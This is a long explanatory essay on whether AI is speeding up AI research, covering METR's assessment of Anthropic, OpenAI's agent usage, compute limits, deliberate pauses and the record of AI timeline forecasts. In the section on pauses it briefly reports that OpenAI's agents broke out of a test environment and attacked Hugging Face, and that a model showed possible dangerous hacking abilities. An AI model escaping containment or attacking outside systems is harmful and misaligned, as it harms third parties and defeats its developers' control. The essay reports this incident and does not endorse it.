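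Progress speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon lets AI speed up research by a further 20%, while the next doubling needs 10% more research than the last. The next doubling then takes 1.1/1.2, or 92%, as long as the last. If it needs 30% more research instead, it takes 108% as long, and progress slows even though AI helps more each time.

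At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, going from a work week to a work-year takes 20 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 16 months, and if each takes 10% more, 26 months. Feedback this weak makes little difference over five or six doublings, but its effect grows greatly over many more. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time, infinitely many would fit into three years, because 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 and so on adds up to 36 months. In practice, something such as a shortage of chips would break the pattern first.

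### More code, more labour and faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, mostly because Claude was writing much of it. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures how much code was added, not how good it is.

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how the eightfold increase might affect a researcher's total output. In every economic model that Kwa (2026) tried, coding agents alone more than doubled output, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

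A common textbook formula shows how a factor of eight can shrink:

research output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, output doubles, because the cube root of eight is two. If code and other work count equally, output rises by a factor of 2.8.

Doubling the research labour doesn't double progress either, because research also needs computing power. If labour and computing power count equally in a formula of the same kind, twice the labour with the same computing power gives √2, or about 1.4, times the progress. Eight times as much code could therefore mean only about 40% faster progress.

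Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, people using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

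### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure progress directly. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

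The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. After also weighing non-public evidence, most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

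The result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released, some of which finished training as late as September or October. Before METR added the newest models, the estimate was about 1.7. thezvi points out that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. This matters for the forecast because a single jump brings the date forward once, while a lasting doubling of the pace halves the remaining wait.

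Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

OpenAI's data also show a smaller change than Anthropic's. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal index since August 2025, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and may cover different models. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so it isn't safe to assume that a doubling at Anthropic holds across the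 industry.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra year, and without AI the company would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

To have this effect, AI must more than double the speed of research itself. Suppose half of normal progress comes from larger training runs, and AI doesn't speed up their growth. For total progress to be 1.8 times as fast, the other half would have to go 2.6 times as fast. By the square-root rule, that would take nearly seven times the research labour. This is far above Kwa's minimum for coding agents alone, but below the 12-fold gain that staff report.

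The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates have recently risen further, and the index has at times understated gains in real-world impact.

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

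Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of its conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that the total speedup did exceed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed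 the company's own early-warning threshold.

METR had not expected to find much acceleration, because research tends to get harder and progress depends heavily on computing, so a large speedup would need a remarkable increase in something else. The staff changed their minds after seeing the data, which makes METR's conclusion somewhat more credible, but outsiders can't repeat the exercise.

### Whether money explains the acceleration

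The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggest instead that spending and other inputs account for much of the rise. A company with more money can run more experiments, buy more data and hire more people, so it would progress faster even without help from its models.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Companies spend much of this revenue on computing, which helps them build better models and earn more.

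METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, which rules out the simplest version of the spending argument. Extra computing for experiments, extra staff and extra data could still have contributed. METR saw figures on all of these, but readers can't check how it separated their effects.

Developers can also raise test scores by letting a model use more computing power per task. Redwood Research tested whether this explains the growth in time horizons by capping a model's cost relative to a human worker's. Even with a cap of 1/32 of the human cost, horizons doubled about every three months. Toby Ord had found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising exponentially, but Redwood Research argues that his method greatly overestimates those costs. Higher spending per task therefore looks like a poor explanation for the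 trend, though it may contribute to it.

Other changes had sped up progress before AI agents did much research. Epoch AI dates the acceleration it found to the arrival of models that reason at length. In the same few months, developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power per answer, so it's hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of these changes.

Spending and help from AI also overlap, because a company that buys computing to run research agents increases both. METR notes that working out how much progress is due to AI also requires estimating what people and training compute contributed. These estimates come late because progress shows up only in finished models.

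### Agents' working hours and people's ideas

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the count includes agents that other agents start and many that run at the same time, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents did three days of a person's work for each day a person worked.

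The October figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May figure, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). It isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure per human workday, because people don't work every calendar day. Over a week, it comes to about 40 agent-workdays, or about eight for each of a researcher's five working days. If the measures otherwise match, agents' running time per human workday rose about 2.6-fold in two months.

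The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October at the prices customers pay, up from about $600 in mid-August. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, $2,400 would pay two people for a day. At the 90th percentile, the cost reached $23,000 a day.

OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without them, so agents raise the team's labour by about two thirds. But the choice was hypothetical, and staff might give up colleagues more readily if their work is limited by computing power rather than labour.

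Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix failed experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Agents now solve many of these problems, which frees time for both the researchers and the teams that helped them.

But agents still need people for much of the work, and over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human intervention. An agent can run all night after making a mistake in its first hour, and those hours still count toward agent-workdays.

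People also still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas behind both models.

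These are recollections from people with a stake in their own ideas, and the two models came out only about two months apart. The change is small, but it came in the part of research where agents had seemed weakest. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old speed, all the work would get done 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with the other 74%. That fits with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant.

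### Chips, harder problems and pauses

If an experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week, a company with 10,000 chips can run ten experiments a week, however many agents it has designing them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this limit. If labour is a poor enough substitute for computing, adding more and more AI labour to a fixed supply of chips eventually achieves very little. Choosing better experiments would help, as in the comparison of three imaginary companies, but only up to a point.

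The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. But OpenAI's computing power has also grown a lot since 2025, so agents may not be the cause. METR foresaw no bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this forecast because its view changed several times as more data arrived.

AI companies could run short of money before they run short of ideas. No industry can keep growing its revenue eightfold a year for long, since after three years revenue would be 512 times as high. Once revenue growth slows, companies can't keep adding chips at the same rate, and AI would have to find a growing share of the improvements to keep progress at the same pace.

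The problems that remain may also get harder. OpenAI expects the parts of research that agents do badly to become the bottlenecks, in line with Amdahl's law. A company could then keep doubling its agents' working hours and gain less from each doubling.

Companies can also slow down on purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some training in response. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. On 7 August, after signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it.

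In the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2%. But computing used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model mostly moved the chips to other research, so a pause delays progress much less than its length suggests unless it also covers the other uses.

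In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, AP reports. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale research continued. Even if all progress stopped for those six weeks, a work-year horizon would arrive only six weeks later. To delay it from 2028 to after 2033, companies would have to stop progress for more than five years in total.

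### What a doubling of pace does to the date

If the pace of progress doubled and stayed there, each doubling of the horizon would take half as long. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and shows when models would reach a horizon of one work-year at 50% success.

| Doubling time | Assumption | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend | March 2030 |
| 3.5 months | The original trend at twice the pace | July 2028 |
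| 3.6 months | Latest reported pace | July 2028 |
| 1.8 months | Latest pace, doubled again | September 2027 |

Doubling the original pace brings the date forward by 20 months. Models have already reached about that pace, so the latest trend gives almost the same date. The last row doubles the pace again, which is a mistake if the reason is that AI is already helping with research. AI helped to build the models that produced the latest trend, so any speed it added is already included in the 3.6 months. Counting it again makes the forecast ten months too early.

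The second and third rows match partly by coincidence. METR compares Anthropic's present pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when horizons were already doubling about every four months. If horizons had sped up as much as Anthropic's index did, they would now double about every two months, but the latest reported doubling time is 3.6 months. Anthropic's newest models are unreleased, and other developers may have sped up less. Some acceleration may therefore still show up in public horizons, but only acceleration that the present trend doesn't already include should shorten the forecast.

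A real doubling of the pace matters most if models start well short of a work week. Starting from the 16-minute horizon at 80% success inside OpenAI, models would reach a work-year in mid-2034 at METR's original pace, or in the summer of 2030 at twice that pace.

But that horizon has been doubling only about every 19 months, assuming all the failed requests were possible to complete. Agents were already helping OpenAI's researchers during that time, so halving the doubling time to account for their help would count it twice. Even if it were halved, models wouldn't reach a work-year until about the end of 2036.

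## What forecasters expect and how earlier forecasts fared

METR's report on Anthropic brought some forecasts forward by years. Five days after it appeared, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecast that AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027. As recently as August, its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call METR's report the biggest reason for the change.

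### The forecasts and what they cover

Almost nobody has forecast exactly when AI will match a year of expert work on every research task. The AI Futures Project instead forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. An AI company with an "automated coder" would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

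The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", and that the company says it is making strong progress. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes this as an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that take weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the forecast precise enough to test, and judged it unlikely to come true.

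For a wider range of opinion, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics and a combined forecast from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold.

| Milestone | Forecast | Compared with a year of expert work on every research task |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project, April 2026) | Median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, mid-2030 for Lifland | Far short, since it covers only programming |
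| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | Likely in 2027 | Beyond it in AI research, but covers no other field |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | 35 to 65% before 2028 | Beyond it for thinking, but may not cover hands-on laboratory work |
| Full automation of AI research (Cotra, early 2026) | 10% by the end of 2026 | At least equal in AI research, but covers no other field |
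| AI researcher (OpenAI) | Target of March 2028, with no probability | Short, since it covers two fields and sets no length of task |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | Early 2027 | Close in breadth, but tasks last weeks |
| Machines better than people at every task (2023 survey) | Median of 2047 | Beyond it |
| All occupations open to automation (2023 survey) | Median of 2116 | Far beyond it, since it includes manual jobs |
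| AGI (Metaculus and Manifold, late 2025) | 50% by 2030 | Depends on each question's definition |

Top-expert-dominating AI is the closest match, because it could do almost any year of research that consists of thinking. If it doesn't arrive before 2028, six years of the seven-year window remain. But the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, allowed for much more delay, giving even an automated coder only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

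### How the AI Futures model gets from hours to dates

The group's December 2025 model starts from METR's chart. A forecaster guesses the length of task that AI must be able to complete, usually at 80% success, before a company could manage without human programmers. Extending METR's trend to that length gives an initial estimate of when AI will reach it.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo changed both main guesses. He cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

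In a rough calculation, such guesses shift the arrival of the automated coder by more than two years. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes in late 2025. If the automated coder requires a horizon of three work-years, that takes 13.7 more doublings, and at 5.5 months each it arrives in spring 2032. If it requires only one work-year, that takes 12.1 doublings, and at four months each it arrives around the end of 2029. About two thirds of the difference comes from the faster doubling and the rest from the lower requirement.

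Nobody knows how long a time horizon should be required. Kokotajlo himself wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or a 100-year horizon would be needed. The two are 10.2 doublings apart, or about three and a half years even if the horizon doubles every four months.

The full model adjusts this simple extrapolation in several ways. It tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. It also allows for the possibility that growth in chips and staff may slow, and that help from AI may speed up progress. Each doubling of the horizon is usually easier than the last in the model. The argument for this is that if AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite on some date, which can't happen if it doubles at a steady rate. Under Kokotajlo's settings, switching to steady doubling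 delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

After the automated coder, the model tracks research judgement, which the group calls "research taste". It estimates how quickly AI goes from automating programming to choosing experiments as well as the best human researcher. Forecasters run many simulations with different values because only some of the numbers come from data and the rest are guesses.

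By August 2026, the group preferred a measure that doesn't require choosing a horizon. AI Futures Project calls it coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where d is the doubling time, u is today's uplift and U is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers. Kokotajlo's estimates were 5 months, 2 and 20, which give 21 months, or May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, roughly his lower bound, the wait would be 44 months, until April 2030.

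The group also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue. Uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### Why the dates moved later and then earlier

In December 2025, the group's new model put the arrival of a superhuman programmer about five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. With Lifland's median settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Corrections to the model contributed more to this change than new evidence did.

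Two of the five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI helps with research before it can do all the programming. Software improvements get harder to find, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, the boost to progress would shrink over time. In the old model, progress stayed twice as fast forever. A programming error had also inflated the estimate of AI's early help. The old model left out the computing that experiments need, and correcting this added another year. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added a year, as did new estimates of how horizons grow.

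News outlets treated the change as if doom had been postponed. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, Kokotajlo said that his expected date was already later than 2027 when AI 2027 came out, and was now around 2030.

The dates then moved earlier in three updates in a row. In April, METR's new results moved the forecasts for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. The August changes were small, but the November changes were large because Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

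Most of the group's simple extrapolations now put a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also selected the earlier simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, and their median was February 2027. That date deserves little weight because it comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. Selecting only runs that also had a speedup of just 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates. The group could not establish why its model had been wrong.

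In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was 2031. By November 2026 he expected one in 2027, and a forecast that changed by four years in eleven months could easily change again. If METR is right, the largest correction of December 2025 went too far, because it lowered the estimate of how much AI would help, and AI now seems to be giving that help.

Other forecasters reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, none had arrived by the end of 2028. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

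These forecasts all rely on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted, so they are not independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the forecasters belong to a small circle, and that even within it, most people think the extreme risks are more likely to be years away than months.

### AI 2027 against events

AI 2027 is easier to check than most forecasts because its scenario gives dates for events. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that events were about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. In February 2026, AI 2027's authors estimated that progress was at about two thirds of the expected pace. In August, they estimated 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. By November, they thought the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the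 scenario.

The February grade and the November comparison don't show progress steadily catching up with the story's predictions, because they covered largely different things. The February grade was based mostly on benchmark scores, data centres and revenue, and the same assessment put AI's help with research at only 17% of the predicted level. The November comparison covered only that help. It may have grown enormously in the nine months between, but nobody measured it well at either date.

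The AI 2027 scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. The scenario also predicted that agents would do better at programming and research than as consumer products. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) finds that this happened. Web browsers with built-in agents struggled to attract users, and a trial with Walmart of shopping through ChatGPT had disappointing results.

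The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes getting chips, but the authors have seen no sign of this. They also doubt that the leading companies are as secure as the story describes. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though they now wonder whether the survey they chose was a good measure.

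AI 2027 was also too fast on the length of tasks models can complete, the measure that matters most here. As *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out, the AI 2027 forecast was that by late 2026 models would do software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The latest reported length is a work week, at a 50% success rate.

### Forecasts from 2023

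Richard Ngo's post on t-AGI lists predictions about what neural networks would do by the end of 2025. He gave each a chance above 50%, so we should expect several to be wrong even if he was well calibrated.

One prediction was that AI would design, write and distribute whole apps, though not the most complex ones. This looks about right, since by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler to detailed specifications. Another prediction, that AI would beat any human at any computer task that takes a typical office worker ten minutes, was premature. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours on software, but its horizon on screen-based work would have been only three to seven minutes if horizons there were still 40 to 100 times shorter.

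Ngo also expected AI to write award-winning short stories and publishable books. Judgments of writing quality are subjective, but Zvi still called AI remarkably bad at writing in *AI #196* (November 2026). Other predictions, such as AI having human-level awareness of its own situation, have no agreed test.

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo also listed what the best humans would still do better. He was right about pursuing a plan over several days and making scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems, but humans didn't stay ahead on theorems for long. Within a year of his deadline, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. In a 2023 reply, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would do the remaining items on the list by the end of 2027, except perhaps manual labour.

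In the same year, Jacob Steinhardt forecast how fast models would think in 2030 and predicted that by then they would be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. The second forecast was about four years too slow. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the machine-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Other forecasters were also cautious. In 2023, the median forecast on Metaculus was that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2028.

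Steinhardt also guessed, very roughly, that a model in 2030 could do several days' worth of human work before someone had to reset or steer it. At the five-fold speed he expected, the model would need human attention every several hours. This has already come true for work that a computer can check, with Claude agents spending 11 days formalising Fermat's Last Theorem with only occasional guidance. It hasn't yet come true in ordinary research, where OpenAI's agents still fail to finish most tasks of two to four hours without help.

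His forecast for machine-learning research looks more accurate. He expected models to run experiments, draw graphs and write up results while people gave direction and judged the outcome. That is close to the "research intern" OpenAI said it had in September 2026.

### Forecasts for 2026

Even forecasts for less than a year ahead went wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains Ajeya Cotra's median forecast, made in January, of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 because recent doublings might have been faster.

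A month later, Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The time horizon reported in November, a 40-hour work week, lies between her two forecasts. At the latest pace, the horizon grows from 24 hours to 40 in less than three months, so her first forecast was only slightly too slow. Her second now looks too fast, because at the same pace a 40-hour horizon would reach only about 50 hours by the end of December. However, METR's tasks are too short to measure horizons this long precisely.

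Ryan Greenblatt acknowledged in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had underestimated what AI could do on software tasks that are easy to check. According to thezvi, he had also expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply a larger speedup.

Forecasters as a whole also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. The public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of forecasting world politics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still predicted progress that was too slow, as did Todd. Company leaders mostly predicted progress that was a little too fast.

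Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress on work that a computer can check, and overestimated it on some other work, including writing and office work on a screen. There are exceptions in both directions. AI 2027 overestimated time horizons on software tasks, and it underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue, which depends on customers rather than on automated checks.

Forecasters' errors about mathematics are therefore a poor reason to move every date in the seven-year forecast earlier. A biologist's year of research includes theorem-like problems, but also computer work and decisions that nobody can check for months. Few forecasts about such work have been tested, and those that have were often too optimistic.

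### How wording changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, the median answers to two questions that sound almost the same were 69 years apart. One was about when unaided machines could outperform people at every possible task, and the other was about when all human occupations could be automated. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better should be able to do every job. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think of employers, customers and laws, or of specific jobs they couldn't imagine a machine doing.

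Answers also depended on how the question was phrased. The survey asked some people for the probability of a milestone by a given year, and others for the year in which it would reach a given probability. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both. But a person might give a 30% chance by 2045 and then, when asked for the year with a 50% chance, contradict that by choosing 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* takes the large differences between the two sets of answers as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the subject.

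The survey also predates models that could reason at length or work as capable agents, so its 2047 median is weak evidence against arrival by 2033. The Metaculus and Manifold forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 is more recent, but it combines questions that define AGI differently, and a system could meet some of those definitions without being able to do a year of research.

### What company leaders stand to gain

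Leaders of AI companies see unreleased models months before outside forecasters do. But they also have reasons to promise a lot, because a company that seems close to automating research can more easily raise money for chips and attract researchers. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

In the filing for that sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, Cotra reports. The threshold is overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic may have had an incentive to exaggerate, since the statement could appeal to investors, but it also had reasons for caution. Companies can face legal claims over misleading statements in such filings, and saying that AI is accelerating invites regulation.

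Companies also judge for themselves whether they have met their targets. OpenAI decided in September that it had its research intern, and it can likewise decide in March 2028 what counts as an automated researcher. Outsiders could test the claim only if OpenAI said in advance which tasks the system must do, for how long and with how much help.

In January 2026, Amodei said AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer. With a few weeks left in the 12 months, his forecast looks too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents still fail at most software jobs when nobody helps them.

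Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts because what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18, or one to three times as long. OpenAI's target is about 15 months away, so the same correction would put its AI researcher between March 2028 and September 2030. Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts, and it doesn't cover how long AI would then need to master fields other than deep learning and alignment.
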